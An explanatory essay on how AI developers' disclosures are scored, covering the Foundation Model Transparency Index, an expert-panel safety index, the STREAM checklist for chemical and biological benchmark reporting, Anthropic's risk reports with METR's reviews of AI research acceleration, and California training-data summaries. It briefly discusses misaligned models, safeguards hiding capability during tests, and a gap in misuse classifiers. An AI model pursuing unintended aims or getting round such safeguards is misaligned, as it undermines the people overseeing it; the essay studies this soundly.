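The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known presence score for AI developers. Foundation models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published three editions of the index, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

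Only 11 of the index's 100 indicators deal with tests for risks, the protections a developer puts in place before release, or risk thresholds, so a company could score well while writing little about safety. The full set includes 34 indicators on how the developer built the model, including its training data and energy use, 30 on the model itself and its release, and 36 on what happens after release.

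### How a company gets its score

In 2025 the process worked as follows, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*:

1. The team wrote the indicators. Each has a question, notes on what earns the point and an example of a good answer.
2. The team contacted 23 companies and ended up scoring 13, each on one flagship model.
3. Seven companies answered all 100 questions in a report. The team searched public documents and wrote reports for the other six.
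4. Two scorers independently gave each answer 0 or 1, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a decision.
5. Each company saw its scores and could correct, clarify or add to its answers.
6. The team settled the final scores and published them with the reports.

The final score is the number of points out of 100.

The scorers do reject some generic text. The index asks developers how they process their training data, and OpenAI answered that its pipeline "includes rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) records a score of 0, with the comment that the answer contains no substantive information. The example answer for this indicator lists six steps, such as removing duplicates and identifying each text's language. CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*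 shows that Google also got a 0 after writing that it acquired data using "most of these industry methods". OpenAI did earn a point for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it.

### Points for "text generation"

The first two editions were more generous. One indicator gave a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the answers they had rewarded were not useful, such as a developer's description of a language model as capable of "text generation", which is true of every language model.

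For 2025, the team rewrote the indicator to require developers to list the capabilities they specifically optimised for during post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data. Seven of the 13 companies earned the point. Others listed things their models did well without saying whether they had trained for them.

The new rule is an improvement because it requires developers to disclose a fact about their own decisions. But "We optimised the model for coding, mathematics and following instructions" would probably pass, and many developers could truthfully publish that sentence. It is still more informative than "text generation", because a developer could have chosen other priorities.

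### The weakest answer that would pass

One way to test an indicator is to look for the least informative answer that would still earn the point. Wan and colleagues define risk thresholds as the levels at which a developer considers a risk unacceptably high, moderately high or low enough for normal use. This invented answer seems to meet that definition:

> We do not release a model if its risks are unacceptable. If they are moderate, we carry out further safety checks, and if they are low, we release it as normal.

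The scorers might reject this, as they rejected "rigorous filtering". But the definition doesn't require a number, a named test, or a threshold set before the developer saw the results. Seven companies earned the point, and a reader who sees only the scores can't tell whether their thresholds are better than this one.

Another indicator concerns which outside parties the developer hired to evaluate the model's risks. As the question is worded, a developer could earn the point by listing names, without reporting what the testers found. Five companies earned it.

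The indicator on risk evaluation is harder to satisfy with generic text, because the developer has to test for risks before releasing the model and publish the results at release. Only four companies did this. One of them, IBM, gave scores for seven kinds of harm, including 0.87 for deception and 0.86 for harmful information, with higher scores being better. These are real results, but IBM did not list how hard the testers pushed the model or what score would have worried the company. IBM was, however, the only company to earn a separate point for publishing the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk evaluation.

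Some generic answers did pass in 2025. One indicator covers the stages of a model's release. Google replied that its approach "may start with testing internally, then releasing to trusted testers externally", and might then open to a small group of users. Wan and colleagues cite this as an example of a company disclosing its release stages. Almost any large developer could have written Google's answer, and the word "may" means Google did not commit to any of these stages for Gemini 2.5, the model in question.

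Developers can earn some points by admitting they don't know the answer. According to the notes for the indicator on how the people who produce training data are paid and protected, a developer gets the point if it discloses that it does not know. This is defensible, since readers learn something when a company admits it never asked its supplier about wages, but that company gets the same credit as one that reports the wages.

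A yes-or-no score can also stay the same when a disclosure becomes less detailed. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported training its model on 768 Nvidia A100 and 2,048 Google TPUv4 chips. In 2025 it reported using about 1,500 processors for its new model, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google. Wan and colleagues note that the second answer is less precise but received the same score.

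Some of the boilerplate in these reports earns no points. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic's report gives the same explanation, that the company withholds proprietary information to protect its competitive position. Google acknowledged withholding information on 30 indicators, but it sometimes gave a reason specific to the question, such as the danger that details about training data would help someone tamper with it. These specific reasons are more useful to a reader, but both companies score 0 on an indicator when they withhold the information.

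### Why the average fell

The average score dropped from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The two editions differ in many ways besides the stricter rules, so the 17-point drop doesn't measure how much generic text those rules exposed.

Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from earlier indicators. Five developers that had averaged about 63 in 2024 were missing in 2025, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

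The published scores allow a fairer comparison:

| Companies included | 2024 average | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 |
| The seven that also wrote their own reports in both years | 56 | 54 |

Among the same nine companies, the average fell by 6 points instead of 17. Without Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, the average hardly changed (last row).

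The stricter rules may still have had an effect. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72, while Meta fell from 60 to 31. The two gains may obscure the effect of harder questions on the other companies' scores. Leaving out Mistral may also make the group look more transparent than it is, because a company that stops writing reports may have become more secretive in general. Some of the losses also reflect decisions unrelated to wording. Mistral's 2024 score was for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download, but for 2025 the team scored it on a closed model.

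Rescoring the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules, at least for the 36 adapted indicators, would be a much cleaner test. The companies and their answers would be the same, so any fall in scores would come from the rules.

### What presence scoring does well

The strongest argument for presence scoring is that people can do it consistently. In 2025 the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers before they discussed them. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. The average score at that stage was about 31, and two people who each gave points at random to 31% of the answers would agree 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69² ≈ 0.57). A standard correction for chance is:

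adjusted agreement = (actual − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.894 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.75

On this scale 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.75 is good. The unadjusted agreement rate was also higher than the roughly 85% in the first two editions, so the stricter rules do not seem to be harder to apply.

The agreement may be less impressive for the answers that matter most. Many answers were "Not disclosed", and two scorers will rarely disagree about those. If half the answers were blank and the scorers agreed on all of them, the 138 disagreements would have come from the other 650, a rate of 21%. Two scorers can also agree that a vague answer meets a loosely worded rule, as with Google's release stages.

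The second argument is that the index has led companies to disclose more. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) reports that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators during the second edition. According to Wan and colleagues, several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for their flagship models. Some also set up internal processes for answering the questions. In 2025, IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. IBM could not have earned that point by rewording its disclosures, because the question requires the cost.

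This is good evidence that a presence score can produce more than filler. But 16.6 is the average number of indicators on which companies published something new, and it doesn't measure how useful the new information was. In some cases, companies clarified that they had not used human workers to create training data.

The team can only get new information from companies that cooperate, and fewer did in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Harder questions may have put some companies off, though they gave other reasons. One said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't regard itself as an AI developer.

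EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, objected that the first edition of the index really measured how well companies had documented a commercial product. The 2025 results lend this some support, since the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. If so, the score partly reflects what customers ask for, and a policymaker worried about biological weapons may need different information.

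### Nearly ten points for replying

During the reply stage in 2025, after seeing their initial scores, companies changed or clarified their answers on about 19 indicators each and gained an average of 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19. These gains made up nearly a quarter of all the points in the final scores.

These points could reflect new facts or better wording, and Wan and colleagues do not separate the two. They say that companies clarified, corrected and otherwise updated their disclosures. A few changes came from the team applying its own rules more consistently.

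A higher score is more likely to reflect new information when the question asks for a quantity, such as the size of the training data. For questions about policies and processes, a company can learn from the first round which phrase was missing and add it. This isn't necessarily bad, because if a developer had a sensible release process and described it badly, the corrected answer is more accurate.

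Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high on average as those the index team wrote for other companies. This suggests the higher-scoring reports had more content, because company staff know facts that outsiders can't find. For 59% of the indicators about how developers build their models, only companies that wrote their own reports scored. But these companies may have been more open anyway. They averaged 4.6 points, against 3.5 for the rest, on six indicators that depend on something the public can already see, such as downloadable weights or a change log.

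The team also showed companies what a passing answer looks like. Almost every answer in IBM's report copies the format of the team's examples. This made the answers easier to compare. Since the examples contain figures and names, a company that copies the format also has to fill in its own. But if an example is vague, the team will get vague answers in the same format. Publishing each company's first answers next to the final ones would let readers judge what the replies added.

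### The same companies before an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, instead has experts read evidence about each company and grade it from A+ to F. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out in the same month as the latest transparency index, and seven companies appear in both. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, repeats the winter grades and adds new scores on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

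| Company | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Expert panel, winter 2025 | Expert panel, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | 2.66 |
| Google | 41 | C | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ | 2.28 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D | 0.47 |
| Meta | 31 | D | 1.32 |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | 14 | D | 0.65 |

In winter, Anthropic came first in both rankings, and the top three companies were the same. The rankings differed most on xAI, which came last of the seven on transparency but fourth with the panel. By summer it had fallen to seventh of the nine companies the panel graded.

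This overlap doesn't validate either score, because the two measure different things. The transparency index rewards a company for disclosing its training data or energy use, whatever those disclosures reveal. The panel judges how safe a company's practices are, including its lobbying, its treatment of whistleblowers and its models' performance in safety tests. A company could be open about poor safety practices or secretive about good ones. The comparison also leaves out IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, since the panel concentrates on companies with the most capable models.

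The summer edition used 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine completed. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts could decide how much weight to give each indicator, so a company could not raise its grade just by covering every indicator.

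No company got above a C+ overall. Besides the scores in the table, the Chinese developer Z.ai received 0.88 and Mistral came last with 0.33. The experts were harshest about plans for controlling future AI systems that might match or exceed human abilities, and gave no company more than a D+ for these.

The panel and the transparency index differ most clearly on thresholds. Seven companies earned the index's point for having them, but the panel found that companies rarely stated them as quantities, so the public could not tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The panel advised Anthropic, its highest scorer, to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the evidence the institute prepares for the panel, notes that one company's framework does not clearly connect its mostly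 qualitative thresholds to particular tests.

A similar gap appears in the results on risk testing. Google and DeepSeek each earned one of the five points for risks in the transparency index, but in the summer the panel gave Google's risk assessment a C+ and DeepSeek's an F. Both companies' documents and models had changed in the meantime, so the comparison is rough. Still, the same score on the index could hide a large difference in the quality of their testing.

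Expert grades have their own weaknesses. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, and without fixed weights an outsider cannot work out why a company got a C instead of a B. The experts also depend on what companies choose to publish. The institute admits that it is hard to tell whether a company has poor practices or discloses its practices poorly, and that it has to assume official reports are true.

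A panel sometimes rewards generic text too. Four of the nine companies had no safety framework of their own, but the institute reports that they got some credit in that area for signing safety commitments, which one expert dismissed as "generic". Some of the panel's indicators are also close to presence indicators, such as whether a company had signed an EU code of practice and whether it had answered the institute's survey.

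### When software does the checking

The 2025 transparency index took its team a year, including weeks of searching through documents. Wan and colleagues therefore tested whether an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 could search for information about the six companies that had not written reports.

On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, while the researchers found information that the agent had missed on 8. The agent also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, and it often took an expert to notice. The researchers used the agent to find evidence and gave all the scores themselves.

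Other projects automate the scoring as well. The AI Transparency Atlas uses language models to score how complete a model's documentation is. This could extend presence scoring to far more models than a team of researchers could read about, including the many from small developers that nobody has checked. For those models, even learning that the developer published no safety tests would be useful.

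*Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, warns that readers may mistake completeness for quality. An automatic score makes that mistake easier, because no one needs to have read the document. Goodhart's law could also take effect faster. A company that replies to the Stanford team gets one round of comments a year, from people who can ask what it meant by "rigorous filtering". With an automatic scorer, a developer could score a draft, add a sentence for each missing item and repeat until the draft got full marks, all in an afternoon and without running another test on the model.

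## What system cards and risk reports mention and what they leave out

Few of the transparency index's questions cover safety tests, so the index can't show how well developers report them. In 2025, three researchers applied a more detailed checklist to system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The checklist covers tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

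### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

The checklist comes from STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks for a model), but not experiments that measure how much a model helps people or testers' attempts to break the model's safeguards. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups.

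| Group | Criteria | One thing a card should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | A sample question and answer |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number of questions |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version of the model that testers used |
| The model's performance | 3 | The uncertainty in the score and the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts scored |
| Interpretation | 5 | The results that would have changed the conclusion |

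At most 23 criteria can apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. Three apply only if people grade the answers, and another three only if an AI model does. Three apply only if there is a human baseline, and two only if there isn't.

STREAM also has two levels of credit. A card partly satisfies a criterion if it contains all of a list of minimum elements, and fully satisfies it if it also contains all or most of a second list. A passing mention that lacks the minimum elements gets no credit, so STREAM is harder to satisfy with generic text than a single yes-or-no question on the same subject.

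### Three system cards from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies released these cards between April and June 2025, before STREAM came out, so nobody wrote them to satisfy its checklist. The results are therefore a useful baseline for judging later cards, whose writers may have read the checklist.

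For most of the tests, two of the researchers separately compared the card with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. Only one did this for Gemini, for lack of time. All three then met and settled disagreements by consensus where they could, and by majority vote in a small number of cases. They then sent their marks to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. All three had helped to write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion meant, but they acknowledge that reasonable people using the same rubric could disagree with some of their marks.

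When each criterion is scored by the best treatment it received in any card, 8 of the 23 criteria earn full credit, 8 earn partial credit, and 7 earn none.

These totals combine the best passages from all three cards, and the description of any one test contains much less information. The table shows two of the o3 tests and the best-documented tests in the other two cards.

| Card | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Criteria that applied | Share |
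|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 | 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 | 22 | 36% |
| Claude 4 | LAB-Bench, on biology research tasks | 11 | 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two tests with equal counts | 5 | 19 | 26% |

The score also depends heavily on how raters treat partial credit. If a rater gave a point for anything that reached the minimum, the combined best passages would score 16/23, or 70%. If only full credit counted, they would score 8/23, or 35%. Half a point for partial credit would give (8 + 0.5 × 8)/23, or 52%. A newspaper could report any of these as the industry's score on STREAM, although all three are based on the same text.

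Some of the gaps would have been easy to fill. All three developers used a version of VCT, the virology test described earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic reported a human baseline without confidence intervals, and Google did the reverse.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed readers that it had improved somewhat but not whether it was capable enough to be worrying. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published research. The model outscored the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. The comparison has a flaw, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. But the main result is alarming enough that readers would want to see it, and Google could have copied the experts' scores from existing papers.

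Reed and colleagues chose these three cards partly for their detail, so the cards were not typical of the industry. Some other companies had published no card for their flagship models, or had written too little about chemical and biological tests to compare usefully with STREAM.

### When two models both score 59%

The virology test in the o3 system card shows how a choice of method can change a reader's conclusion even when the developer discloses that choice. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59%, the same as its earlier model o1. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments, and that safeguards strong enough for o1 would be enough for o3.

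OpenAI had asked o3 and o1 to pick a single correct answer to each question. SecureBio later published a recommended method in which a model must identify all the correct answers. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The second version is harder. If a question has five options, a model that guesses when asked for the one correct answer will be right 20% of the time. If any combination of the options could be correct, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible answers (counting "none of them"), and a guess will be right about 3% of the time. A model that recognises one correct option but is unsure about the rest would get the mark on the easier version and probably miss it on the harder one. The easier version therefore can't show which of two models knows more if both recognise one correct option.

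Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached saturation, the point at which better models no longer score higher. That could happen even at 59% if many of the remaining questions were flawed or far too hard for both models.

The gap of 9 points on the harder version is probably not due to chance. If each model answered all 322 questions in the final test once, the standard error of the difference would be:

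√(0.44 × 0.56/322 + 0.35 × 0.65/322) ≈ 0.038

That is 3.8 percentage points, so the gap is about 2.3 standard errors. The two rounds of testing also used slightly different questions, because OpenAI had an early version of the test. The change in format therefore might not explain the whole difference in results.

OpenAI stated in the card that it had used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. A rater checking whether the card described the question type would have been right to give the point. But readers also needed a warning that equal scores might reflect the limits of an easy test. OpenAI gave a clear explanation of this kind for ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it "harder and more realistic".

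The format also matters for tracking progress. The pre-release OpenAI model that scored 52.0% in SecureBio's later testing presumably took the harder version. Someone who compared that figure with o3's 59% would think OpenAI's models had got worse at virology.

### What none of the three cards contained

Three of the seven missing criteria matter most for judging whether a test supports the developer's conclusion: a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed that conclusion.

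The Claude 4 card shows why a sample question is useful. One of its tests consisted of 33 private questions about biological weapons, including "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". A reader can't tell whether the model had to recall textbook facts or work out a plan. A score of 50% would be reassuring on easy questions and frightening on very hard ones. With only 33 questions, that score would also have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, but not knowing what the questions were is probably a bigger problem.

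Developers have reasons to keep questions private. A question might reveal something dangerous, and future models may memorise the answer if the question gets into their training data. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can black out a pathogen's name, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study, and that publishing one question carries much less risk of contaminating training data than publishing the whole test.

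Developers often gave some basic information about elicitation, but not enough for a reader to tell how close the results came to the model's full ability. OpenAI acknowledged in the o3 card that its evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". This is true of almost any test of a model, so any developer could publish the same sentence. Only the details of the elicitation can help a reader judge how far above that bound the model's real ability might be.

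McCaslin and colleagues describe a related problem, in which developers report results only for a model with its safeguards on. The model's refusals then make it look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around the safeguards. Developers may also leave out details of elicitation that could help attackers or competitors. STREAM lets them show those details instead to an outside party that attests to having seen them.

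The last missing item is what Reed and colleagues call a falsification condition. OpenAI used thresholds for its tests internally. Anthropic went further and published a threshold for individual benchmarks, but it did not state how it would combine the results. Suppose a card lists six tests with a threshold for each, and the model crosses two of them. The developer should conclude that the model is dangerous if crossing one threshold is enough, and that it isn't if four are required. A reader who knows all six thresholds and scores still can't tell which conclusion the developer should have reached.

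A developer might object that experts should judge risk by weighing all the evidence together rather than by counting thresholds, especially while nobody is sure what the tests mean. Reed and colleagues accept this. They recommend that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a much higher risk, which they could revise later. This would be weaker than a binding rule, but a developer that changed its mind after seeing the scores would have to do so openly, and readers could ask why.

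### How cards have changed since

Reed and colleagues had the general impression that system cards were becoming more detailed. The 2026 documents include some of the details missing in 2025, such as SecureBio's account of testing GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards.

Another example is the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, in which METR (2026) explained the basis for its preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made one staff member available for an interview. METR also used background information from its earlier work and ran a few tests itself during 10 business days of access to the model and its written reasoning. Anthropic did not pay for the work. METR drafted the statement, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

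A presence indicator for outside testing would give a developer the same point for writing, "An independent organisation assessed the model before release." METR's version shows that the assessment depended heavily on what Anthropic chose to report. It also names the tests METR ran, so another researcher could look them up and argue that they were the wrong ones.

Falsification conditions seem to have improved less, as Mowshowitz's complaint about the Claude Mythos 5.2 card suggests. A longer card does not solve this problem, because a developer could print all 212 benchmark scores, with a page on each, without saying which ones it would have treated as a reason to delay the release.

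### A right conclusion with weak evidence

In a risk report, the developer must argue from the evidence to a judgment about how dangerous its models are, not just report test results. A report can therefore contain evidence on every subject and still make a poor argument. Anthropic's February 2026 report is an example.

In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report, using some non-public information, and agreed with the conclusion. But it thought the evidence in the report was inadequate, and it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. METR agreed because of information from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public reports that the model had automated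 a key field of research.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the survey's framing could affect the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

Of these faults, the small sample is likely to matter most, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 people receive a survey, 19 answer that the model can't do their job, and one leaves the question blank. As many as 15% of all staff might still say that it can (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Counting the blank as a "no" lowers that limit only to 14%, whereas a survey of 200 people with no positive answers would lower it to about 1.5%. The miscount is harder for outsiders to spot, though, because they would need the original responses to find it, while they can see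 that a sample is small if the developer reports its size.

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. A rater checking the report against a list of topics might have missed this gap in the reasoning, because the report did discuss automated research.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

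Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, covered February to July and included much that a cautious company might have left out. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its ratings for two of its four categories of risk, although none went above "low". It raised one of them after discovering a gap it had missed for eleven months in the classifiers that help prevent chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of these reports, credited Anthropic in *Anthropic Risk Report* with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

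The report also makes some of its reasoning easier to challenge by dividing Anthropic's case about misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend) into eight numbered claims. One is that catastrophic harm from a certain kind of unknown misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A critic can dispute that claim without addressing the other seven. But "somewhat likely" is vague, and one reader could easily take it to mean 55% and another 80%.

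The most disputed passage concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version, Anthropic reported a considerable speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

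The public sentence is true of both 1.97 and 1.2. Someone who believed a company's research was 20% faster would plan very differently from someone who knew that the pace might already have doubled. A reader who followed Grossman's advice about apples and assumed the worst figure consistent with the sentence would have guessed 1.99, very close to the actual figure. Few people read company documents that way, and a reader who did so with every sentence in a 186-page report would often be wrong.

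The factor of 2 matters because it is part of a threshold in Anthropic's policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to reach the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from other inputs such as more computing power.

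The first condition includes expectations, so a company could truthfully write that its research was not yet twice as fast even if it had already reached the threshold. The August sentence satisfies an item such as "The developer reports how much AI is accelerating its research" without revealing whether this has happened. A better item would require the developer's central estimate, its range, and whether it expects to cross the threshold before the next report.

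Reviewers disagreed about when Anthropic crossed the threshold. METR judged that the models Anthropic had on July 15 might plausibly have already crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation or see the unredacted findings, concluded in November that the company appeared to have crossed it. Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on November 10 it stated that it had. It based this statement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

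### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR carried out a much larger investigation alongside its review of the August report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for over eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

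Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The table shows how much METR's estimates varied.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
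| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the same analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Some of METR's alternative analyses produced figures as low as 1.1, which would seem almost impossible from the interval alone. Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The news agency AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. This leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the result applies to other work.

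METR's figure contradicts the August report less directly than it might seem to. Anthropic estimated how much faster its research was with AI than it would have been without it, whereas METR measured the acceleration from all causes and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If research was moving at 2 times its old pace, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. The two estimates also describe different months, and Anthropic's models improved in between.

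Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in its rate. Data on unreleased models makes that argument hard to sustain. Including it also raised the estimate from about 1.7 times, the figure in the system card for a Claude Haiku model, to about 1.9. As with the virology test, a reader could have had accurate figures and still reached the wrong conclusion, in this case because some models were missing.

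Outsiders can check only part of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

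The redaction of the bottlenecks may be the most serious loss for readers. If research soon runs short of computing power, or of experiments that people can run quickly, a doubling of its pace might not last. METR could share its overall judgment, but readers could not weigh those obstacles for themselves. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That argument has some force, since even a warning without figures can speed up a competitor in Ding's model of rival laboratories. It also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material they would have found dangerous to publish.

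A review without redactions is not necessarily more informative. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, and did neither. But the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so they saw much less that Anthropic might have wanted to remove. A rater who subtracted a point for each redaction would score this review higher than the one based on eleven weeks of internal data.

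METR also disclosed facts that affect how far to trust its investigation. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, but urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

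## Disclosures written to satisfy a legal list

Some disclosure checklists are set by law. California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers twelve items. The state can sue over a missing item, whereas a rater can only withhold a point. These summaries are the clearest example of what developers write when a statute lists the subjects to cover but leaves the amount of detail open, although the law isn't about dangerous capabilities.

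### Twelve items in 270 words

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about 270 words long and covers all the company's systems at once. The table matches its answers to the twelve items in the law.

| Item | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers |
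| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps systems "better understand human language and the world" |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" (words or parts of words, for text) |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright, trademarks, patents or public domain | Some data "may be protected by copyright" and some is in the public domain |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Partners provide access to some of it |
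| Personal information | Some data "may include" it |
| Aggregate information about consumers | Some data "may include" it |
| Cleaning or processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| Collection period | From about 2018, and still continuing |
| Date of first use | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Yes |

A generous rater would give OpenAI 12 out of 12, even though it names no dataset or partner and leaves out trademarks and patents. It gives a single date of first use, 2021, for all its datasets, so a reader can't tell which data went into which system. The law requires OpenAI to say whether the data includes personal information, and its answer, "may include", would be true of almost any large collection of web pages.

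Anthropic's summary is longer and covers the items one by one. The law firm Goodwin's guide, *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed using a general-purpose web crawler, while OpenAI did not explain how it collects public data. Anthropic named no datasets either.

Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues that Anthropic's summary doesn't meet even the wording of the law. Four of the answers are particularly weak:

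- For the number of data points, Anthropic gave "billions of tokens". Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Johnston thinks Anthropic's figure is too low by a factor of at least 10,000.
- For the collection period of public data, Anthropic referred readers to each model's system card. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, its latest public model at the time, did not give one.
- Anthropic gave no dates of first use, in the summary or in that card.
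- For aggregate consumer information, it wrote that the data may include some "to the extent such information is present" in its sources.

A rater who gave a point for every item Anthropic addressed would award 12/12. One who agreed with Johnston about these four items would award 8/12, or 67%.

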